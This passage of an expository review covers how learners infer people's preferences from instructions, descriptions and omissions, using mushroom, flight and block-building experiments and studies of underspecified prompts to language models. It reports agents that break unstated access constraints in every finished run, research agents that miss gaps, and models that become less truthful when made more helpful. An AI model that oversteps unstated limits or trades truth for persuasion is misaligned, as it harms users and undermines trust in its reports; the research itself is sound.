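| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). It nearly matched the human learners, even though they could also learn about the rewards from their score, which they saw after every level. But some human learners ignored their teachers and some teachers misunderstood the task, so the human score of 44.3 is not the highest possible with such messages.

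The published comparison adds both biases at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The inference from silence may account for most of the improvement, or it may have hurt performance by less than the other bias helped. The pragmatic learner's advantage was largest on descriptive messages, where it scored 58.2 to the literal learner's 40.6 in a separate test, but both biases affect those messages, so this result doesn't separate them either.

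The second bias might also help for a reason unrelated to Grice. The robot decides what to collect by randomly sampling a value for each feature from its beliefs. If it knows nothing about yellow circles, it will sometimes guess that they are excellent and head for the wrong corner. Lowering the value of everything the teacher hasn't mentioned keeps the robot on the objects she has praised, which could raise its score even if her silence carried no information.

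Live teachers could also correct the robot's mistakes. The advantage of live teaching over replayed messages grew from level to level, which Sumers and colleagues attribute to teachers responding to what the robot had done. If the robot wrongly avoided a good object because nobody had mentioned it, the teacher could see this and tell the robot that the object was good. Inferring from silence is much less dangerous when the speaker can see the results and has nine more chances to correct them.

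### Instructions, descriptions and the horizon

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues restricted what people could say, which let them write down an exact speaker model and test it. People played the mushroom guide from the simulations. Green was worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spots were worth 1, a plain surface 0 and stripes −1. A spotted green mushroom was therefore worth 3.

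The 99 people who passed the experimenters' checks each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances. They chose each utterance from menus, either an instruction to take one of the nine kinds of mushroom or a description giving the value of one feature. Every tourist was about to pick a mushroom from the patch on the screen. Some would then visit one or three more patches that the guide could not see, so the horizon H was 1, 2 or 4. As in the simulations, the guide in the model weighs the present patch against H − 1 average future ones. Here we divide the total by H, so U is an utterance's average usefulness per patch.

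Suppose the present patch contains three red mushrooms, one spotted, one plain and one striped. A literal listener who gets an instruction takes the mushroom it names, or picks at random if that mushroom isn't there. After a description, he estimates what each mushroom is worth and usually picks the best. Using the paper's setting for how reliably he does so, we can work out U for four utterances:

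| Utterance | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| "Spots are worth 2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The instruction is best for a tourist who visits only this patch, but it soon becomes less useful as the tourist visits more, because two-thirds of other patches contain no spotted red mushroom. The remark about green is useless in this patch, but it is the best of the four utterances for a tourist who will visit four patches.

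People roughly followed this pattern, mostly giving instructions to tourists who were visiting one patch and descriptions to the others. Sumers and colleagues then gave the 2,772 utterances to five kinds of listener and calculated how much reward each kind would earn in an average future patch. A listener who knew everything would earn 1.75 there.

| Listener | Reward in an average future patch |
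|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 |

In the simulations, a listener that assumed too long a horizon did worse than a literal one, but with real guides, both listeners that assumed a fixed horizon did better than the literal listener. The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that was given the true horizon, presumably because guides advising a tourist with a particular itinerary did not always speak as the model predicts.

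Sumers and colleagues set how reliably the guide is assumed to pick the best utterance by trying ten values on these same utterances and keeping the one that worked best. This probably inflates the pragmatic listeners' results a little, but it doesn't account for their advantage, since the listener that inferred the horizon earned at least 0.85 at all ten values.

The average advantage of pragmatic inference came entirely from instructions. Compared with literal interpretation, it raised the reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. A pragmatic listener who hears "Take the spotted red mushroom" infers that it was probably the best in the patch, and so learns something about the value of spots and colours, whereas a literal listener learns nothing about any other mushroom.

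This inference requires only that the guide recommend good mushrooms. Milli and Dragan's literal robot makes the same kind of inference from movements, because it assumes that people do what is best by their own reward function. The "literal" learner in the mushroom experiment is therefore much weaker than the one in the experiment with demonstrations, and a pragmatic learner could beat it more easily.

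The advantage is also smaller when the listener can learn by trying mushrooms. Sumers and colleagues measured the listener's regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best mushroom. After 25 choices, regret was 12.14 without advice, 10.23 with advice taken literally and 9.55 for the listener that inferred the horizon. Most of the benefit came from having any advice. But following advice literally kept reducing the listener's reward, because 57 per cent of the instructions named a mushroom that was not the best of its kind everywhere. A listener told to take plain green mushrooms had to keep taking them even after learning that spotted green ones were probably better.

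### True statements where an exaggeration would pay

Pragmatic inference made learning from descriptions worse because the guides were more truthful than the model assumed. In the first mushroom table, the false statement that spots are worth 2 scores higher than the true statement at every horizon. The listener's choices are partly random, and a larger number makes him follow the advice more reliably. In the example patch, it raises his chance of taking the spotted mushroom from 91 to 99.5 per cent. A guide who cares only about the listener's reward should therefore exaggerate.

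Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) had already found this in simulations in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*. Speakers who maximised the listener's reward in the current context made true statements only 36 per cent of the time. Their listeners earned 1.28 on average, compared with 0.54 when a speaker chose true statements at random. But across all contexts, the false statements did slightly worse than true ones, earning 0.52 compared with 0.54.

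These simulations also explain why picture-description games can't show what speakers are aiming for. In these games, a listener who knows which object the speaker means also knows which one to click on. A speaker who wants to inform the listener will therefore choose the same words as one who only wants him to click on the right object. The two speakers might choose different words only when a false belief can lead the listener to a good choice.

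Real mushroom guides almost always gave the true value, even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more. A pragmatic listener that assumed guides cared only about reward did not take "Spots are worth 1" at face value, and assigned a substantial probability to spots being worth 2. It therefore discarded accurate information that the literal listener kept.

The experimenters excluded anyone who gave false values on more than one of eight test questions. Nobody could fail these questions by exaggerating, because the largest value they offered was 1. But the screening may still have favoured people who thought accuracy was the point of the game.

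In a later pair of experiments, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested a speaker who cares about both truth and the listener's choices. In the first, people's utterances fitted a combination of the two aims better than either alone. In the second, where the aims conflicted, people traded one off against the other by degrees instead of always putting one first. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write the combination as:

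U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Helpfulness is the reward the listener can expect, and honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The weight λ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about truth, to 1, for one who cares only about the listener's reward. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, code documentation that restates the 2023 model, gives fitted weights of 0.55 when people chose freely among 30 statements and 0.75 when they decided whether to endorse a given one. As expected, the weights fell when people were pushed towards truth and rose when they were pushed towards relevance, ranging from 0.15 to 0.90.

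Applied to the patch with three red mushrooms, the two weights give these scores:

| Statement | Helpfulness | U when λ = 0.55 | U when λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green is worth 2" (true, useless here) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| "Spots are worth 1" (true, useful) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| "Spots are worth 2" (false, useful) | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The guide prefers the useful truth at both weights, because the exaggeration adds only 0.13 to the listener's reward. If she has to choose between a useless truth and a useful falsehood, she tells the truth at the lower weight and the falsehood at the higher one. This fits how the strangers rounded the time when precision didn't matter and gave the exact minute when it did.

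Given this result, a learner can put more weight on the literal content of a description than a purely reward-maximising speaker model would allow. It should also expect people to be less exact when an approximation would serve the listener just as well. Here the speaker model underestimated how far people's literal words could be trusted, which reduced reward by a small amount, 0.07 per description. The learner lost some information but did not become confident of something false, which can happen when a learner assumes too much about what people would have mentioned.

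Liu and colleagues put language models in the guide's place, which bears on reward learning because a designer might use a language model to predict what people would say. They found that when GPT-4 Turbo reasoned step by step before answering, it balanced honesty and helpfulness much as people do and shifted the balance when the instructions stressed one or the other. In several smaller models, reasoning first made the advice more helpful and often less truthful. These models date from 2023, so the particular weights they gave honesty and helpfulness are weak evidence about current models. But a designer who uses a language model to simulate speakers would need to check it against people, since a change in the prompt can alter how truthful the simulated speaker is.

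### Requests for flights

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied messages that people wrote freely, whereas the mushroom guides picked theirs from a list. The setting was also closer to an ordinary request. One player, the customer, received a set of invented preferences over eight features of flights, such as the airline, the price and the number of stops. She and an assistant then saw three flights, and she wrote a message about the one she wanted. In each of five further rounds, they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess her preferred flight or ask her for another message. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20, so the customer had a reason to write messages that would still be useful in later rounds.

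Customers differed in how much they revealed about their preferences. One wrote only "jetblue one". Another wrote that she would never fly with Delta or American if she had a choice, and explained that long stopovers let her rest or see the sights. Many messages fell in between. For example, "One stop that is short" identifies a flight and reveals part of what the customer likes.

Lin and colleagues' speaker model allows for both functions. It supposes that a customer with reward function R chooses her words partly to point to the best flight on offer and partly to describe R:

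P(u | R) = n × P(u | best flight) + (1 − n) × P(u | R alone)

The weight n represents how nearsighted the speaker is, meaning how much she cares about getting this flight compared with explaining her tastes. Lin and colleagues set it at 0.5.

As a simplified example, suppose the customer is equally likely to like JetBlue and not mind about price, or to like expensive flights and not mind about the airline. The JetBlue flight is the most expensive of the three, so she would want it in either case, and she could call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". She says "the JetBlue flight". If she is only picking out a flight, the learner should still consider both preferences equally likely. If she is only describing her tastes, the learner should be certain that she likes JetBlue. With n at 0.5, the probability of her words is 0.75 if she likes JetBlue and 0.25 if she likes expensive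 flights, so the learner is 75 per cent sure that she likes JetBlue.

The same difficulty arises with the customer who asks for "the small blue pin" and may or may not care whether it's blue. The speaker model doesn't resolve this difficulty, but it keeps the learner from being sure of either interpretation.

Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from 813 games. They tested how often the inferred reward function picked the right flight in 1,000 random sets of three flights. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

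| Learner | Right flight |
|---|---|
| Uses only the flight the message points to | 52.8% |
| Uses only the message as a description of tastes | 57.8% |
| Uses both | 59.1% |
| Knows three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

Using both sources helped, but most of the improvement over the first learner came from treating messages as descriptions. Even the best learner still had to guess much of what the customer wanted, because what it knew about her was equivalent to knowing slightly fewer than three of her eight preferences (last row).

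The descriptions helped most after one or two messages, because customers tended to mention their strongest likes and dislikes. Later the flights helped more, because customers kept mentioning the same few features, while each new set of three flights revealed something different about their trade-offs. A customer who mentions JetBlue in five messages and never mentions stopovers may therefore just have stronger feelings about the airline, so her messages are not five separate signs that stopovers don't matter to her.

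Lin and colleagues compared the speaker model with two learners that guessed the customer's tastes directly from her message, without estimating how likely she was to choose that message over others. These learners were right 53.6 and 52.7 per cent of the time. The paper compares them with the full model, which was right 59.1 per cent of the time, but neither of them used the flight the message referred to. The fairer comparison is with the description-only learner, which was right 57.8 per cent of the time. This puts the benefit of the speaker model at four to five percentage points.

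That benefit is evidence for a kind of pragmatic learning that doesn't require the speaker model to follow Grice's maxims. Lin and colleagues trained the descriptive part of their speaker model on what customers in the game had written, so if customers tended to leave out minor dislikes, the model could learn this from the examples. They also tried making this part reason about what a listener would come to believe, as an RSA speaker does, but this didn't improve the results.

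The test data limit what the experiment can show about poor communication. Lin and colleagues tested their learners on the 91 games with the highest scores, because the players had understood each other best in those games. Assistants would have lost points when their customers left out something crucial, so those games are less likely to be in the test. The learners might be less accurate with such customers, and the speaker model might help less.

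### Why the speaker assumption helped in these experiments

In Milli and Dragan's test on demonstrations, assuming that people were teaching did not help, even when they were trying to teach. Several features of the experiments help to explain why the results with language seem to contradict this.

The pragmatic learners were compared with weak literal learners. The robot's literal learner had no sensible way to interpret "pink circles", and the literal mushroom listener could not generalise from an instruction. Where the literal interpretation was already informative, as it was for descriptions of mushrooms, pragmatic inference made the results slightly worse. This agrees with the result for demonstrations.

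Speakers also had little chance to forget anything. The mushroom guides could open a window listing the value of every feature, the robot's teachers could see the value of each object, and the flight customers had their eight preferences in front of them. A customer who didn't mention stopovers had probably decided that something else mattered more. Someone looking for a flat and her agent have no full list of features, but the learner in these experiments did, so it could identify exactly what the speaker had left out.

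The experimenters also told speakers how their words would be used. The guides knew how many patches each tourist would visit, and the flight customers knew that the assistant would later have to choose for them. In ordinary requests, people may not know whether a system will use their words once or store them as evidence of their preferences. A listener that infers the horizon can allow for this, but Sumers and colleagues tested it only on speakers who had read the tourist's itinerary.

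Finally, the researchers fitted their speaker models to people playing the same game. Sumers and colleagues tuned the robot's −30 penalty for unmentioned features by trying different values, and Lin and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of games. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot, by contrast, relied mainly on a theory of how people ought to teach. Fitting a model to data is reasonable, but the fitted values may not suit another task. A penalty that works when a teacher can mention only three colours and three shapes could do a lot of harm when a request leaves hundreds of things unmentioned.

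The two experiments with free text used language technology that is now old. The robot recognised colours and shapes from lists of synonyms. The flight learner used BERT, an early language model, and its component for matching messages to flights was right only 74 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues found that skipping the misread messages improved the inferred rewards, so a learner built on a current model should infer rewards better just by misreading fewer messages. But understanding a speaker's words isn't enough to interpret what the speaker leaves out. In the block-building game, models from 2025 understood the instructions well but still filled in missing details in much the same way for a speaker who had proved unreliable as for a reliable one.

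None of these speakers was describing their own preferences. Lin and colleagues suggest studying how people communicate their real preferences, and letting the learner ask questions based on what it is still unsure of. Real preferences would make the learner harder to score, because there would be no list of right answers to compare with its guesses.

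## What people leave out when they instruct language models

People who type a request to a language model usually want something for themselves, but a chat log records only what they typed. Researchers can study the omissions by looking at what people add when they try again, or by deleting part of a complete request and measuring how much worse the result becomes.

Some omissions do no harm because the user has no preference. Someone who asks for a poem, for example, may be happy with any metre. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish these cases from omissions where the user does care. She may expect the system to work out what she means, trust its judgement, or discover her preference only when she sees a result that violates it. Even these omissions do no harm if the model happens to do what she wanted.

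### What people add when they try again

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations between one such agent and three junior researchers, and kept those in which the researcher reworded the question after reading an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45 per cent lacked limits such as a period, place or population, 37 per cent lacked precise technical terms, and 33 per cent lacked preferences about the answer, such as its format.

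The count excludes every conversation in which the first answer was good enough, so it doesn't show that 87 per cent of all questions are incomplete. Also, not everything the researchers added was something they had forgotten. Someone who uses a technical term in her second question may have learned it from the first report.

Larger collections of chat logs exist, but they are hard to use for this purpose. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports that an earlier study of public logs, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy and colleagues, 2024), found minor and severe underspecification in equal proportions. Filtering can also hide the worst cases. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT exchanges,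 but leaves out inputs that were too ambiguous to categorise.

People also add words that reveal little about what they want. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2023 study of prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which found that as people kept trying, their prompts grew longer and more complex and came to include terms such as "4k" and "trending". These terms tend to improve the pictures regardless of their literal meaning. A learner that inferred a taste for popular things from "trending" would misread the prompt, because people use the word to get better pictures.

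### Gaps that the model fills as the user wanted

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They compiled 60 requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products, such as that a travel adviser should remind people about visas. They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task, and checked whether the output met the other half too.

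In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The remaining cases were not all failures, since a requirement met 90 per cent of the time would also fall below this threshold. The model reached the threshold more often for requirements about format (70.7 per cent of cases) than for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather (22.9 per cent). On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 per cent.

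Models also met 65.2 per cent of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts when the prompt didn't state them. Developers therefore seem to ask for much that the model would do anyway. A learner shouldn't infer from such an instruction that the model's default behaviour was wrong, just as a listener shouldn't infer from "the small blue pin" that there is another small pin of a different colour.

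Silence is ambiguous here in a way it wasn't in the earlier examples with flats. A regular user who likes short paragraphs and knows the model writes them has no reason to ask for them. Her silence means she is satisfied, but a pragmatic learner that ignores the default will infer that she doesn't care about paragraph length. The mistake is harmless until the default changes. Yang and colleagues found that when developers switched to a newer version of a model, compliance with 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 per cent, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to write text that readers could skim.

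The particular rates are probably out of date, because the models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and versions of Llama 3. A language model suggested most of the requirements, and a requirement stayed on the list if at least one of three people thought it important. The experiment therefore measures how well models guess plausible wishes, not how often real users leave out wishes that the model fails to guess.

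### Gaps that the model fills wrongly

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm omissions do when a model acts on a computer as well as writing text. They took 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and wrote complete instructions for each. In other versions they left out the goal, the context (for example, which data source to trust) or the constraints on what the agent could access or do. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). The table gives averages over all 20 combinations of model and harness.

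| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When a user leaves out the goal, the results suffer, but she can see that the work isn't done. If the constraints are missing instead, the agent finishes just as often as when they are included, but every finished run breaks a rule she never stated, and she may not find out until later. Agents act as though anything she didn't forbid were allowed, which a pragmatic learner would also conclude if it assumed she had mentioned every rule that mattered.

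The figure of zero doesn't estimate how often agents break real users' unstated rules, because Huang and colleagues chose tasks that had such rules and supplied tools that could break them. An agent with no hint of a rule also couldn't know it was breaking one. When the instructions mentioned the constraints but left their scope unclear, agents did both in 33.7 per cent of runs.

The two GPT-5.6 models succeeded most often with complete instructions and least often, on average, with incomplete ones. Following complete instructions well is evidently a different skill from handling incomplete ones.

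Wrong guesses are also hard to spot in research reports. Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark questions and scored three agents' reports against what the complete question had asked for. Leaving out the scope or replacing a technical term with a vague one lowered the scores significantly in most comparisons. Leaving out preferences usually mattered less, but only 150 questions had preferences to remove, compared with 477 for scope, so an effect was harder to detect. The citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on a somewhat different question without noticing.

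A model doesn't always recover when the user supplies a missing detail later. Laban and Hayashi split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

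Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived complete. Models that received all the pieces at once did 95.1 per cent as well as with the original, so rewording wasn't the cause. Models tended to commit to an answer early and then keep building on it. For GPT-4o, a final message restating everything raised the score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when given all the pieces at the start. People routinely repair such misunderstandings in conversation, so a user may reasonably expect to be able to start with a rough draft of her request.

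These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the size of the drop may have changed. The simulated user always revealed every detail eventually. A real person may never mention some of them, so the drop could be larger in practice. It could also be smaller, because the simulated user gave details one at a time and a person might give several together. But in a follow-up with two GPT-4o models, splitting an instruction into just two parts made the results much less reliable.

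Direct comparisons of simulated and real omissions are rare. Wen and colleagues had a language model remove details from the researchers' final questions, then asked another model to distinguish the results from the researchers' own first attempts. It was right 58 per cent of the time in one run and 54 per cent in another, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The simulated questions therefore sound natural, at least to a language model, but the test doesn't show that people leave out the same details.

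### The cost of saying everything

Users could avoid all of these losses by stating every requirement, but models follow long lists less reliably. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7 per cent of requirements when a prompt stated only one. When a prompt stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent and a Llama model 79.7 per cent. Users may therefore do better to leave out requirements that the model already meets by default.

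Wagner and colleagues argue that there is also a limit to what is worth putting into ordinary words. Suppose it takes H bits of information to pick out one exact result, such as one particular image, and a user's request requires only σ of them because she would accept many results. Describing a specialised subject in ordinary language costs at least Δ extra bits, which they call the translation gap. A formal language, such as computer code, has no such gap but has to specify the whole result, with R bits of redundancy. The lengths are then:

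Ordinary language: at least σ + Δ

Formal language: H + R

Ordinary language can be shorter than code only if σ is less than H + R − Δ. If H is 100, R is 10 and Δ is 30, that limit is 80 bits. A loose request with a σ of 20 bits might take 50 bits in words, compared with 110 in code. A strict request with a σ of 90 bits takes at least 120 in words, so code is shorter.

The theorem concerns the length of instructions and assumes that the user already has a result in mind. It leaves out the effort of learning a formal language or working out what one wants. Nobody has a formal language for describing a pleasant flat, but a letting agency's search form, with boxes for price and number of bedrooms, is partly formal, and Wagner and colleagues recommend combining formal and natural language. A form also reminds people of things they would have forgotten to mention, a benefit the theorem doesn't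 cover.

### Partners who each know a different part

A user and an assistant often each know something the other doesn't. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studied an extreme version of this with language models in every role. Three director models each saw one side of a target block structure and gave instructions to a fourth model, the builder. None of them could see the whole structure.

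In 20 turns, teams with GPT-4.1-mini as builder raised the share of the structure that was correct by 6 to 8 percentage points. Teams whose members could all see every view raised it by 10 to 16 points, and a single model working alone with every view raised it by over 60. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from having to communicate at all. But the comparison overstates this effect, because the single model also had a tool that used the real target to suggest three legal moves at each step.

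VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that false instructions did the most harm, followed in order by irrelevant, excessive and ambiguous ones. We can't use this ranking to judge omissions, because they measured breaches of Quantity by message length, which tests Quantity-2, the maxim against saying too much. They also prove that an instruction is fully actionable only if it follows all of Grice's maxims, but their definition of actionable is very demanding. A director who knows nine facts that the board doesn't yet show, and correctly states one of them, scores only 1/9 on one of the definition's conditions, even though that fact may be all the builder needs to place the next block.

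The experiment suggests that a listener's strategy should depend on the speaker. Telling the builder to check instructions against Grice's maxims raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points when GPT-4.1-mini gave the instructions, a borderline significant gain. The same advice made almost no difference when GPT-5.4-mini gave the instructions, perhaps because they needed less interpretation.

### Two speakers who omit equally often

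The block-building study by Bila and colleagues separates how often a speaker leaves something out from whether the listener can recover it. Each of the two scripted speakers left out a colour or number in 12 of 20 instructions. Filling in the missing detail from the previous structure gave the wrong result for eight of one speaker's omissions and for none of the other's. A learner that only counted omissions would find no difference between the speakers.

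The models identified one speaker as harder to follow but gave the wrong reason. When asked afterwards to compare the two, they answered that the unreliable speaker left out information more often. A learner that made this mistake might correct the wrong part of its model of the speaker, raising its estimate of how often the speaker omits things instead of lowering its trust in the context.

GPT-5.1 built the fewest correct structures in the version with questions, but a model's score also depends on how many questions it asks. A correct structure earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 10, and each question loses 5. We can use these values to calculate each model's average score for a session of 40 instructions and compare it with three simple policies that make no other mistakes.

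| Builder | Questions per session | Correct structures | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.75 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never asks, always follows the context | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every omission | 24 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only the unreliable speaker | 12 | 100% | 340 |

Gemini asked about nearly every omission and received correct answers, but scored lower than GPT-5.1, which asked very few questions. Even with those answers, Gemini got about one structure in seven wrong. None of the models did as well as a builder that always trusted the context. The reported total of 168 questions implies only four sessions per model, so small differences between the models mean little.

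People asked the unreliable speaker questions in about 19 per cent of trials and the reliable speaker in about 14 per cent, including the half of participants who never asked anything. This shows that they distinguished between the speakers. It doesn't show that they would have scored better than the models, because they lost no points for asking and got no answers.

All three models now have successors. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that deciding when to ask is still a problem for newer models, although the study's tasks don't test whether a model adapts to a particular speaker.

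### Whether questions make a speaker model unnecessary

If questions carried no penalty and people always answered them correctly, an assistant could ask about everything and would not need to infer from silence. In the block game, asking about every omission would then earn the full 400 points. Bila and colleagues added a penalty for each question because, in a trial run without one, models asked about almost every omission. The larger the penalty, the more the assistant needs to know about the speaker before it asks. At 5 points a question, asking only the unreliable speaker earns 60 points more than asking both. At 10 points, asking only the unreliable speaker earns 280, never asking earns 240, and asking both earns 160.

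An assistant must also suspect that something is missing. Wen and colleagues found that all three research agents most often answered incomplete questions with no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Their reports tended to lose more quality in these cases than when they hadn't noticed, probably because the gaps they notice are more serious.

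In the computer tasks, agents were more likely to notice a missing goal than missing constraints, because they can't start without a goal but can work without knowing that a constraint exists. Agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete instructions. Estimated success rose by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraints were. Their figures imply that agents asked in at least 24 per cent of runs with a missing goal, and in roughly 5 to 10 per cent of those with missing constraints.

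How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked in 26.6 per cent of incomplete tasks on average, while those in the other three asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent. Designers can therefore make an assistant ask more often without training a new model, but they still have to decide what it should ask about.

Whether the learner should ask depends on its model of the speaker. Take the woman who says nothing about noise, with the invented numbers from before. A learner that expects her to mention quiet if it matters to her puts the probability that it matters at 0.05, when the correct figure is 0.30. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for needlessly restricting the search to quiet flats and 4 for giving her a noisy flat when she needs quiet. The misled learner expects to lose 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 by ignoring noise, so it will ask only if the loss from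 asking is below 0.2. With the correct probability, it would expect to lose 1.2 by ignoring noise and 0.7 by restricting the search, so it would ask if the loss from asking were below 0.7. If that loss is 0.4, for instance because the question annoys her, the misled learner won't ask when it should.

The learner also needs to know how far to trust the answer. Suppose that a quarter of the people who need quiet say "no" when the agent asks whether noise matters, because they are in a hurry or picture only the street and not the neighbours. If everyone else answers correctly, the probability that quiet matters after a "no" is:

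(0.30 × 0.25) / (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70) = 0.10

The question reduces the uncertainty a good deal, but a learner that takes the answer as final will still be wrong about one such customer in ten. None of the experiments with language models measured this remaining error. In the block game, a program gave brief, correct answers. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user was given the whole instruction, and Huang and colleagues assumed in their estimate that the reply supplies everything missing.

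Real users may not have an answer. A junior researcher may not know the technical term, and a first-time tenant may not know how much noise she can stand. Asking such people to choose between examples may work better than asking them to describe what they want. An agent could play the tenant a recording of each street at night, so she could choose without having thought about noise beforehand.
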